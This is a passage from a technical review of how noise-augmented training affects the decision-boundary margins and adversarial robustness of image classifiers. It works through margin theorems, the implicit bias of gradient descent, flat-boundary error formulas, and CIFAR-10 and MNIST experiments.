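The alternative is to use much longer noise and accept a margin that is a small fraction of the noise length, but noise that is too long mixes the classes. Rajput and colleagues prove this for a dataset of two points 2γ* apart. If one point has at least 16d noisy copies and the noise length r is at least about 15√d γ*, then with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−d/6) no flat boundary separates the two classes. At d = 3,072, these thresholds are 49,152 copies and noise about 832 times as long as the margin γ*.

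The data remain separable if r is at most √(d/(β ln N)) γ*, where N is the number of copies per point and β is a constant that sets the safety factor. Hardly any copy then moves as far as γ* towards the boundary, so the original maximum-margin boundary still classifies all the copies correctly.

The main theorem covers this second range. It says that there is a universal constant C such that, if each of n original points has N ≥ Cd copies and r stays within the limit just given, then

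$$\alpha(S,S')\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/d)}{d}}\;r$$

with probability at least 1 − ne^(−d) − nN^(1−β/2). The published theorem has N^(1−β) in the last term, but the proof drops a factor of 2 from an exponent. The correction changes the numbers below without changing the form of the result.

With r at its limit, the guaranteed share of the best margin is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\gamma^*}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/d)}{8\,\beta\,\ln N}}$$

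If N = d², the two logarithms differ by a factor of 2 in every dimension, so the share stays constant as d grows. A total of about nd² copies is therefore enough for a constant fraction of γ*, and this number is polynomial rather than exponential. Rajput and colleagues leave open whether linear classifiers need that many.

### Why the copies enclose the original point

The proof rests on convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape containing them all, like a rubber band stretched around pins in a board. If a flat boundary has all the copies of an image on one side, it has their whole hull on that side too. So if the hull contains a ball of radius ρ around the image, every separator must stay at least ρ away from it. The steps are:

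1. Suppose the hull of N copies does not contain the ball. Then one of its flat faces passes within ρ of the image.
2. That face lies on a plane through d of the copies, and the other N − d copies are all on one side of the plane.
3. A random copy lands on the far side of such a plane with some probability p, so all N − d avoid it with probability at most (1 − p)^(N−d).
4. There are at most "N choose d" ways to pick the d copies that define a face. Multiply the probability in step 3 by this number to bound the chance that any such face exists.
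5. With ρ set to the value in the theorem, the product is below e^(−d) once N is at least Cd.

Adding up the failure probabilities for n images gives the term ne^(−d). The other term accounts for the chance that some copy crosses the maximum-margin boundary.

Here the noise is short enough that almost none of the copies cross the maximum-margin boundary, whereas in the two-dimensional drawing a quarter of them crossed the boundary and pushed it outwards. The protection comes instead from having copies on every side of the image, which takes a great many copies when the dimension d is large.

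### The numbers for CIFAR-10

This example assumes, generously, that the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images fall into two linearly separable classes. Rajput and colleagues do not compute C, so the example also assumes that it is at most 10. The theorem then applies once each image has 30,720 noisy copies, or about 1.5 billion copies in total. At one byte per colour value, the copies would take up 4.7 terabytes.

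Under the published formula, β = 3 would be enough, and the guaranteed margin would be 9.6% of γ*. With the corrected exponent, β = 3 gives no guarantee for this many images. Setting β = 5 brings the chance of failure below 1%. The guaranteed margin is then 7.5% of γ*, and the noise is 7.7 times as long as γ*.

The table compares this case with others. The upper bounds hold with 99% probability, and γ* is always a ceiling.

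| Noise length r | Copies per image | Guaranteed margin | Upper bound on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ* | 10 | none | 0.11γ* |
| γ* | 30,720 | 0.01γ* | 0.13γ* |
| 7.7γ* | 10 | none | 0.83γ* |
| 7.7γ* | 30,720 | 0.075γ* | γ* |
| 7.0γ* | 9.4 million | 0.13γ* | γ* |

In the first two rows, multiplying the number of copies by 3,072 barely changes the upper bound. Using longer noise vectors raises the bound far more. The last row uses d² copies per image, 307 times as many as the row above it, but the guaranteed margin less than doubles. This theorem never guarantees more than a quarter of γ*, however many copies the trainer adds.

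With the usual ten stored copies per image, CIFAR-10 exceeds the minimums of 3,073 points and one copy per image, so a positive worst-case margin is not ruled out. Copies of neighbouring images might keep a flat boundary away from an image that its own ten copies do not protect. But the lower bound requires thousands of times more copies, and the theory does not guarantee a useful margin at ten. In the fourth row, the true worst case could be anywhere between 7.5% and 100%.

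Clustered data can need fewer copies. Rajput and colleagues show that the trainer can perturb only a set of representatives if every original point is close enough to one of them, though this halves the guaranteed margin. With the settings in the fourth row, every point must be within 0.037γ* of a representative. Only near-duplicate images would meet that condition, so the saving is probably small for photographs.

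### Curved boundaries

If a classifier's boundary can take any shape, no finite number of noisy copies guarantees a margin, because the boundary can curve between them. Rajput and colleagues therefore consider only classifiers that meet a condition they call "respectful."

A classifier is ε-respectful if, whenever a group of training points with the same label fits inside a ball of radius ε, it gives that label to their entire convex hull. At ε = 0, the classifier only has to label the training points correctly. At ε = ∞, it must label the whole convex hull of each class correctly, as every linear separator does. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, is ε-respectful if ε is less than half the distance between the classes.

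The hull argument then applies with almost no change. If r is at most ε, all the copies of an image fit inside a ball of radius ε, so a respectful classifier must label their hull correctly, including the ball of radius ρ inside it. The lower bound is the same as in the linear case, but the original classes no longer need to be linearly separable. For some datasets, Rajput and colleagues also prove an upper bound that matches apart from constants, so the formula can't be improved by much for this wider family.

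The weaker assumption has two drawbacks. First, for some datasets, bounded perturbations must include at least d + 1 copies of every point to guarantee any positive margin. For 50,000 images, that is about 154 million rows, roughly 300 times as many as ten copies of each would give. Second, if the data are not linearly separable, a respectful classifier is only guaranteed to exist when ε is below a quarter of the distance D between the classes. Noise of length D/4 with 30,720 copies guarantees a margin of about 0.0024D, which is half a percent of the best possible margin, D/2, although Rajput and colleagues think their limit on ε may be stricter than necessary.

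Trained networks are probably not respectful in this sense. Rajput and colleagues support the assumption by citing a finding that leading networks often keep the same label along the straight line between two points of the same class. But a line between two images covers very little of the hull of 30,720 copies. An adversarial example within that hull would break the condition, so assuming the condition already excludes the errors that the defence is meant to prevent. The architecture doesn't enforce the condition either, because a ReLU network's linear regions can be much smaller than the noise, so the boundary can bend between copies.

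### Training does not pick the worst separator

The theorems so far describe the worst classifier that fits the data, as if an enemy had chosen it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the parameters a short step in the direction that reduces the loss, and it does not choose among the separators at random. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for a linear classifier with logistic loss and a small enough step size, it heads for the maximum-margin separator from any starting point. After t steps the weights are

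$$\mathbf{w}(t)=\hat{\mathbf{w}}\ln t+\text{a much smaller remainder},\qquad \hat{\mathbf{w}}=\arg\min_{\mathbf{w}}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_2^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_i\,\mathbf{w}^{\top}x_i\ge1$$

where the labels y are −1 or 1. This happens because logistic loss never quite reaches zero. Once every point is on its correct side, the weights keep growing and each point's pull on them shrinks exponentially with its score. The points nearest the boundary soon supply almost all of the gradient, and they push the boundary away from themselves. *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) extends the result to training in small batches with a fixed learning rate.

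For linear classifiers this undercuts the case for noise. On clean data the worst-case margin is zero, but gradient descent approaches γ* anyway. On noisy data it approaches the maximum-margin separator of the noisy rows, whose margin on the original points can't be larger than γ* and may well be smaller. So with unlimited training time, noise cannot improve the L2 margin of a linear classifier and can only leave it alone or reduce it. (Soudry and colleagues analyse boundaries through the origin. Adding an intercept in the usual way changes the limit slightly, because the intercept then counts towards the norm.)

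Training time is limited, though, and the margin approaches γ* very slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and γ* shrinks only like 1/ln t, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. By contrast, Rajput and colleagues' guarantee takes effect as soon as the classifier gets every noisy copy right, although long noise vectors leave less room between the classes and may make this take longer.

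In March 2026, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved that the same slow rate holds in a very small nonlinear network. It has two ReLU neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1 on a line, so the best boundary is at 0 and the best margin is 1. Once the network classifies both points correctly, gradient descent does approach the best boundary, but for almost every starting point the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t. In the late stage of training, the boundary sits at

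$$x^{\star}(t)=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}$$

where w and b are the neurons' weights and biases. The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting values, and the denominator grows only like ln t.

They also ran 10,000 simulations with a standard random initialisation. In 2,368 of them the network learned to classify both points, and in more than a tenth of those the numerator settled at 1 or above. In those runs, getting within 0.01 of the best margin would require a denominator of at least 100, which would take more than 10^40 steps.

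Slow convergence alone doesn't show that gradient descent leaves the margin small. Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitive, and it is for the last percent of margin, but with a numerator of 1, the margin is already 0.9 when the denominator reaches 10. That is far better than the 7.5% that 1.5 billion noisy rows would guarantee in the CIFAR-10 example, although the comparison is loose because one result concerns two points on a line and the other a worst case in 3,072 dimensions.

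### Where the bias of gradient descent stops helping

For larger networks, a more serious problem is that gradient descent maximises a different margin. Earlier work showed that for ReLU networks without bias terms, and for two-layer ones with them, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps tends towards a stationary point of this problem:

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta;x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i$$

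Here Φ is the network's output and θ contains all its parameters. This quantity measures confidence relative to the size of the parameters, whereas robustness depends on distance in input space. The two agree for a linear classifier but can conflict for a network.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that, on some datasets, gradient descent finds non-robust two-layer ReLU networks even though robust ones exist. The inputs have length √d, where d is their dimension, and point in nearly perpendicular directions. They construct a network that classifies all of these inputs correctly and withstands any L2 perturbation of length up to a constant times √d. But when the number of examples is proportional to d and their inner products stay bounded, a perturbation whose length does not grow with d can change how the network found by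 gradient descent classifies every example. The same vector works for the whole dataset, added to examples of one class and subtracted from those of the other.

The proof requires a small dataset. For inputs in random directions with d = 3,072, its condition allows only about eight examples. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation still flipped almost every label when the dataset was much larger than the dimension, so the effect seems to hold well beyond the cases the proof covers.

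Noisy copies of one example point in roughly the same direction unless the noise is much longer than the example itself, so an augmented dataset breaks the theorem's condition that inputs be nearly perpendicular. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether networks trained on noisy copies are fragile or robust. It does remove the objection that noise augmentation is unnecessary because gradient descent would find the widest input margin without it.

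Many trainers also use Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, and this changes which margin grows. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that Adam tends to maximise the margin relative to the size of the largest parameter when the learning rate decays quickly enough. In a linear classifier, this margin is the distance to the boundary in the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the input. Attacks on images usually limit one of two other norms.

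Even that tendency depends on the learning rate. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, November 2026) proved that, with a constant learning rate, Adam does not maximise any single standard margin in deep linear networks with more than two layers. The final direction depends on where training started. Someone training with Adam therefore can't count on it to widen the L2 margin, which makes the worst-case theorems more relevant again.

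Adversarial training leads gradient descent towards a robust solution more directly than random noise does. According to *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026), gradient descent on logistic regression with L-infinity attacks tends towards the robust maximum-margin direction, which accounts for the attack. With random noise, gradient descent maximises the margin of the randomly drawn copies.

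### A separate radius for each point

A single noise radius for the whole dataset is limited by the closest pair of points with opposite labels. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) gives an example with four points in the plane. The two on the left are 0.2 apart and the two on the right are 1.1 apart, and each pair has opposite labels. If all four points have balls of the same radius, the two on the left overlap once the radius exceeds 0.1, although the right-hand points could each have a radius of 0.55.

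Chowdhury and Urner's remedy is to set the noise radius for each training point to a fraction c of its distance to the nearest training point with a different label. The trainer then draws m copies uniformly from the ball of that radius around the point. If c is at most 1/2, balls around points with different labels never overlap, so no input can appear with two different labels.

They prove that this does not spoil a nearest-neighbour classifier. Assume that every possible input has one definite label and lies in the unit cube, and let s be a distance such that at most a share η of inputs lie within s of the true boundary. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's error rate after augmentation is at most about η, for any number of copies m, if the number of original examples is at least

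$$n\ \ge\ \frac{1}{e\,\eta\,\delta}\left(\frac{3\sqrt d}{s}\right)^{d}$$

This guarantee covers accuracy, not margin. It is also of no practical use for images, since it requires more than 10^4,600 examples when d = 3,072 and s = 5. The published version, Chowdhury and Urner (2022), *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, presents the result as evidence that robustness and accuracy need not conflict.

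Their experiments are much smaller. They trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons on five shapes in the plane, with 1,000 original points and four noisy copies of each. They used c = 2/3, which is larger than the proof allows. A test point counted as a failure if the network got it wrong or changed its answer on any of ten random draws from a ball around the point, with a radius of half the distance to the nearest point with the opposite label. On the Sines shape, the failure rate was 28.8% without augmentation, 16.9% with the best fixed radius and 14.0% with adaptive radii. Adaptive radii had the lowest failure rate on four of the five shapes.

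On six small real datasets, adaptive radii lowered the failure rate on four compared with no augmentation, but raised it on the heart disease and Parkinson's data. The test favours the method because it sets its radii by the same rule as the training. It also uses random draws, which can find most nearby errors in two dimensions but would miss nearly all of them in an image.

For images, the safe choice of c ≤ 1/2 makes the noise about as short as the margin it is supposed to produce. Rajput and colleagues' upper bound implies that the number of copies must grow exponentially in this range. Even 30,720 copies at that noise radius are only guaranteed to enclose a ball with 1% of the radius. *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (2022) suggests that the practical limit may be lower still. On common benchmarks, the largest perturbation that deep networks could train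 on without losing robustness and accuracy was less than half of the smallest distance between neighbouring points. Rajput and colleagues' linear theorem allows random noise several times as long as the margin, because little of the noise points towards the other class, but the theorem does not cover deep networks.

Researchers have also tried per-example radii in adversarial training, where the attack finds the relevant direction and the number of copies matters much less. One method, MMA, sets each example's radius to the length of the shortest perturbation that fools the current network. According to *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), MMA did not beat standard adversarial training against strong attacks such as AutoAttack.

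## Measurements of the boundary: random errors and the nearest error

The margin theorems cover linear and "respectful" classifiers. Trained image networks are neither, so researchers have measured them directly. Around a test image, they can measure how often random noise causes an error and the distance to the nearest error an attack can find. That distance estimates the image's margin, but it is much harder to measure well than the error rate. If the boundary is flat, the noise error rate determines the margin exactly.

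### The flat-boundary formula

Suppose a network classifies an image correctly and a flat boundary passes at L2 distance m from it. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. For Gaussian noise that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, in any number of dimensions. The network makes an error when this variable exceeds m, so the error rate is

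$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad m=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this formula to argue that adversarial examples are no closer than one should expect. Suppose a linear classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of an image wrong at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. In three dimensions a typical noise vector has length 0.17, so the nearest error and a typical noisy copy are at similar distances. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image the typical length is 5.54, so even with a flat boundary, a typical noisy copy is 24 times as far away as the nearest error.

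Under this formula, the margin grows slowly as noise errors become rarer. At σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the margin only from 0.23 to 0.31. A margin of 0.5 requires an error rate of about 3 in 10 million.

### Ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, the distance to the nearest error would be 2.33 times that σ. For most images, the distance they found was close to this value.

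In one close match, an ordinary network got about 1.7% of a CIFAR-10 image's noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.05, which gives a flat-boundary distance of 0.11, and PGD found an error at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the noisy copies that the network got wrong. The network got the average wrong too, although it was only 0.33 from the original image, compared with about 2.8 for a single noisy copy. Averaging cancels the random parts of the noise and keeps the small step towards the boundary that all the errors share.

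The formula fits other images less well. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". From this rate, the formula estimates a distance of 0.25 to the nearest poodle error, and an attack targeting that class found one at 0.19. But an untargeted attack found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance estimated from the poodle errors.

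On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one that Mądry and colleagues had released, and one they trained on fresh Gaussian noise, with σ chosen at random between 0 and 0.4. Both Gaussian and adversarial training increased the noise a network could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error found. Gaussian training increased noise tolerance more, while adversarial training increased distance more. The adversarially trained network was also the furthest from the flat-boundary line, with its nearest errors farther away than its noise tolerance would imply if the boundary were flat. Its true distances may have been larger still, because the search stopped at 1 and recorded anything beyond that as 1.

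Robust accuracy under 100-step PGD followed the same order, with adversarial training highest, then Gaussian training, then ordinary training. Ford and colleagues call the gain from noise moderate. These results predate AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

Their results on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of test images with common kinds of damage, show more clearly what noise training improves. The figures are accuracies averaged over five levels of severity:

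| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Changed contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 53.3% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 68.8% | 77.0% |
| Gaussian, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 81.5% | 58.9% |
| Gaussian, σ up to 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 84.5% | 41.5% |

Gaussian training carried over well to other kinds of pixel noise, but it did serious harm when the contrast changed. At the most severe contrast setting, accuracy fell from 85.7% with ordinary training to 19.4% with σ up to 0.1. The benefit is therefore fairly specific to noise. (Ford and colleagues also proposed noise tests as a check for gradient masking.)

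### Noise errors on new images

Training on noise doesn't remove noise errors from images the network has never seen. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The gap grew with the noise:

| σ in training and testing | Noisy training images | Noisy test images |
|---|---|---|
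| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

This limits the practical value of the margin theorems. The network nearly met their condition of classifying the noisy copies correctly, but the theorems concern the margin around training points, and an attacker usually starts from a new image.

The errors were spread across many images. In a network that Ford and colleagues trained and tested with noise at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate under noise of at least 1 in 1,000. If the boundary is flat, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31.

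### A limit that holds for any boundary

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, limits the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error for a boundary of any shape. If the network gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, this median is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches the limit exactly. So a network that gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1 has an error within 0.23 of at least half of the copies.

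Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran PGD from every copy to find a nearby error. In all five networks, the median distance from the noisy copies to these errors was already close to the limit. Increasing that distance further would therefore require the networks to make fewer errors on noisy images.

The inequality covers the noisy copies but not the clean image at their center, which can be farther from an error or much closer. Clean images are farther from an error in the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, for example. This network appears to have learned to apply a threshold to each pixel, so small changes have no effect. It resists small attacks well, but at σ = 0.3 it classified only 78.2% of noisy digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

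The second case matters more for noise training. A thin spike of errors can come very close to a clean image yet take up so little volume that random noise almost never lands in it. Researchers still propose measures that would miss such a spike. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, score a trained network by its squared error on test inputs with added Gaussian noise and do not search for the nearest error.

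### Uniform noise from other shapes

The √d rule of Franceschi and colleagues uses the distance to the boundary to calculate how large the noise must be to change the label in a given share of draws. The exact factor depends on the shape of the noise. Franceschi and colleagues derived it for Gaussian noise and for uniform noise from the ball of any Lp norm, including L1, L2 and L-infinity. For a linear classifier with weights in a random direction, the required noise size is the product of the distance, the factor below and a constant that depends on the share.

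| Noise | Norm for noise size and distance | Factor | Value at d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | L2 | √d | 55 |
| Euclidean ball | L2 | √d | 55 |
| Cube | L-infinity | √(2d/π) | 44 |
| L1 ball | L1 | √(2d ln d) | 222 |

The two rows use different measures of size and distance. In the cube row, the noise size is the cube's half-width and the distance is the largest change to any one pixel, so the smaller factor doesn't mean that cube noise does more damage.

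For Gaussian noise, this is Ford and colleagues' formula rearranged, and the constant is 1/|Φ⁻¹(μ)|. It equals 0.46 when μ is 1.5%, the share that Franceschi and colleagues used in their uniform-noise experiments. The noise must then be about 26 times as long as the distance to the boundary for a CIFAR-10 image, and about 180 times as long for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 numbers. Franceschi and colleagues' general theorem gives a looser range for the constant, from 0.35 to 1.13.

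The results extend to boundaries that are only nearly flat. The boundary must stay between two planes at (1 − γ) and (1 + γ) times the distance m from the image, both parallel to the plane that touches the boundary at its nearest point to the image. The lower and upper bounds then loosen by the same two factors. But the boundary must stay between the planes as far out as the noise reaches, which is dozens or hundreds of times m. Franceschi and colleagues support this assumption with cross-sections of an ImageNet network's boundary along random directions, which look very flat, and note that exceptions do no harm if noise rarely lands in them.

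### Two thousand random perturbations per image

Sutton and colleagues bounded the share of Euclidean ball noise that crosses a flat boundary. If the ball has radius δ and the boundary is at distance ε from its centre, then

$$P(\text{crossing})\le\frac12\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

The piece of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside half of a smaller ball of radius √(δ² − ε²). Volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so the piece makes up at most ½(√(δ² − ε²)/δ)^d of the original ball's volume.

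This exponential decline is consistent with the flat-boundary formula, which does not depend on the number of dimensions d, because the two results hold different quantities fixed. Sutton and colleagues keep the total length δ constant as d grows, so the noise in each coordinate shrinks. If σ stays constant instead, δ grows like σ√d and the bound approaches ½exp(−ε²/2σ²). For Ford and colleagues' example, this limit is 3.3%, and the exact value is 1%.

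Sutton and colleagues also repeated their CIFAR-10 test with random perturbations several times as long as the attack. They again counted an image as susceptible to noise if any of its 2,000 perturbations changed its class. To find the attack's length, they tried 256 evenly spaced distances up to 5 along a single gradient direction and took the shortest one that changed the class.

The table compares the results with the bound. The measured figures are medians over nine class pairs and cover only test images that the attack could flip.

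| Noise length, relative to the attack | Bound on crossing, per draw | Bound for any of 2,000 draws | Images that changed class at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹³ | 10⁻¹⁸⁹ | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 6 × 10⁻²⁵ | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 10⁻⁷ | 0.02% | 40.57% |

Under the flat-boundary bound, there is essentially no chance that noise five times the attack's length would change the class of even one image in the whole experiment, yet 2.57% of the images changed class. The share ranged from 0.10% for frogs and horses to 16.57% for aeroplanes and trucks. On ImageNet, at ten times the attack's length, 2.5% of attackable images changed class for one network and 1.4% for another, while the bound is around 10⁻³²⁹ per draw.

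The theorem is correct, so at least one of its assumptions must fail when ε is the attack's length. One possibility is that the nearest error is closer than the one the attack found. The attack followed a single straight line, so its length is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. If a flat boundary lay at 0.30 of the attack's length, about one in 2,000 noise draws five times as long as the attack would cross it. For draws ten times as long, a boundary at 0.59 of the attack's length would give the same rate. The attack would therefore have to overestimate the distance by a factor of roughly three for a few percent of images and by a factor of less than two for many others, which is plausible for an attack that takes one gradient and never corrects its direction.

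By the same reasoning, the cat image's 83 errors in 2,000 draws on the aeroplane-and-cat network correspond to a flat boundary at distance 0.61, less than a third of the attack's length of 1.94. For an aeroplane image with 4 errors, the flat boundary would be at distance 0.20, and the attack's length was 0.39.

Sutton and colleagues also showed that random tests work worst on classifiers with a margin between the classes. They considered two classes that fill the two halves of a ball, with the boundary between the flat faces. The chance that noise changes a point's class stays fixed as the dimension grows if the halves touch, but falls exponentially if there is any fixed gap between them. Even a small margin is therefore enough to make random sampling miss nearby errors.

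### How much curvature it takes

The other possibility is that the boundary curves towards the image. Sutton and colleagues proved a version of their bound for curved boundaries, but it allows only a small slope relative to a flat plane. At five times the distance to the plane, a slope of about one in five is enough for the boundary to reach the image within the noise's range, and the exponential guarantee no longer holds.

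A short calculation shows how curvature changes the flat-boundary formula. In each sideways direction, let κ be the boundary's curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best. Count it as positive if the boundary bends around the image. A sideways step of size u then brings the boundary closer by about ½κu². Noise takes such a step in every sideways direction at once, and for Gaussian noise u² averages σ². If K is the sum of all the curvatures and no few directions dominate it, then

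$$m\approx-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\tfrac12\,\sigma^2K$$

A boundary can look flat over the distance of an attack and still bend enough to matter over the larger distance that noise covers, because with 3,071 sideways directions, K can be large even if the curvature in each direction is tiny. For the cat image, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.35 in each direction. If the attack's distance of 1.94 was correct, K must be about 22 to explain the 83 errors. The average curvature is then 0.007, which is the curvature of a circle of radius 140. Such a boundary departs from a flat plane by only 0.014 within 2 units of the image, but it comes 1.3 units closer over the 19 units that the noise covers.

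### Boundary geometry in 2026

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured distance and curvature much more thoroughly. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in two architectures, using 100 test images that both kinds of network classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the nearest error in any direction, then for the nearest error at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 perpendicular directions.

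Their accuracy figures for one pair of networks imply the following counts, out of 100 images:

| Error found within L2 distance | Ordinary, nearest direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, nearest direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
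| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, the typical nearest error was just over 0.1 away. Even in the tenth direction, every image had an error within 0.5. Adversarial training increased the typical distance to the nearest error to between 0.5 and 1. Architecture made much less difference than the training method.

Paiton and colleagues also searched in random directions between the perpendicular ones. The boundary usually stayed close there too, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions. They take this as evidence against isolated pockets of errors and sharp protrusions of the boundary. This result makes the thin spike described above less likely as a general account of ordinary networks, although 50 directions are a small part of 3,072. They also recorded distances only where the boundary lay within the valid range of pixel values, sometimes in as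 few as 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network.

Paiton and colleagues found that, near test images, the boundaries of ordinary networks bent away from the image on average. This makes K negative in the formula above, so noise errors should be rarer than with a flat boundary. If the same holds for Sutton and colleagues' networks, curvature cannot explain the excess of noise errors in their data, and the better explanation is that their attack overestimated the distance to the boundary. The same may not hold, because Paiton and colleagues measured curvature on only 50 images, in networks with a smoother activation function and ten classes instead of two.

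They also found that the boundary curves more in adversarial directions than in random ones, which fits the flat cross-sections that Franceschi and colleagues saw. Adversarial training flattened the boundary and moved it farther away. The distances they measured are upper bounds, since a better search could find closer errors.

None of their networks had been trained on noise. An earlier study, *Heating up decision boundaries* (2021), compared the boundary geometry of networks trained on clean data, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.4, and with FGSM examples. The measurements by Ford and colleagues, now seven years old, remain the most direct evidence here on distances to the nearest error after noise training.

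### From a difference between networks to an effect of training

Ford and colleagues' comparison does not isolate the effect of noise, because they trained the Gaussian network with different code from that used for Mądry and colleagues' ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Other differences in training could explain part of the difference in distance.

The flat-boundary formula links noise errors to distance within one network, so it doesn't determine what changes when a trainer adds noise. Suppose that training halves the noise errors. If the boundary stays flat, it must have moved away from the image. But the distant parts of the boundary could instead have bent outwards, which would lower K and leave the nearest error where it was. Gaussian training raised noise tolerance more than it raised distance, as one would expect if some of this bending happened, but Ford and colleagues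 did not measure curvature. Sutton and colleagues' counts of random errors describe networks after training, so they can't distinguish the two cases either.

The formula suggests how far noise could push the boundary directly. Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training lasted 200 passes. With fresh noise on each pass, each image appears with 200 noise vectors. Once an image's error rate falls below 1 in 200, often none of its noisy copies will be misclassified. With a flat boundary, this happens at a distance of 2.58σ, which is 0.26 for σ = 0.1 and 1.03 for σ = 0.4. This is not a strict limit, because correctly classified copies still add some loss when they land near the boundary, and copies of neighbouring images may also help. Measuring how far the boundary actually moves requires training networks that differ only in their noise, as Sutton and colleagues did in a separate trial.

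## Trials with stored noisy copies

Two groups have trained image classifiers on noisy copies that they generated once and reused in every training pass, and both reported large gains in robustness. Zantedeschi and colleagues used ten Gaussian copies of each image in 2017, and Chernyak and colleagues used ten uniform copies in 2021. A stronger attack soon reduced the 2017 gain to a modest increase in the size of the change needed to fool the classifier. Nobody appears to have published a similar re-test of the 2021 result, and its best figures seem more likely to reflect failed attacks than robust networks.

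### Ten Gaussian copies per image

Zantedeschi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with noise of σ = 0.3 on MNIST and σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10. They also tried a bounded ReLU, whose output cannot exceed 1, hoping to stop small changes from growing as they pass through the layers.

To justify averaging over a finite number N of copies, they gave a bound on the chance that this average differs from the true expected loss by t or more:

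$$\Pr(\text{error}\ge t)\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2N}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

For ten copies at σ = 0.3, the bound on the probability of an error of at least 0.1 is 57%, which is a weak guarantee. The bound also assumes that the loss changes no faster than the input, and it applies to a fixed network, not one trained on those same copies.

In their main white-box test, they increased the size of an FGSM attack until the network's prediction changed. They recorded the perturbation's size relative to the image's norm, and the distance from the altered image to the nearest training image. They also measured sensitivity, the average norm of the loss gradient at the test images. The sensitivity figures are for MNIST, and the others appear to be too.

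| Training | Accuracy after attack | Relative perturbation | Distance to nearest training image | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 52.07% | 0.202 | 3.90 | 0.0609 |
| Label smoothing | 37.06% | 0.152 | 3.18 | 0.2289 |
| FGSM adversarial training | 56.44% | 0.226 | 4.33 | 0.0748 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 73.32% | 0.308 | 6.64 | 0.0741 |
| Gaussian copies | 73.96% | 0.440 | 10.36 | 0.0244 |
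| Gaussian copies, bounded ReLU | 69.56% | 0.471 | 9.31 | 0.0753 |

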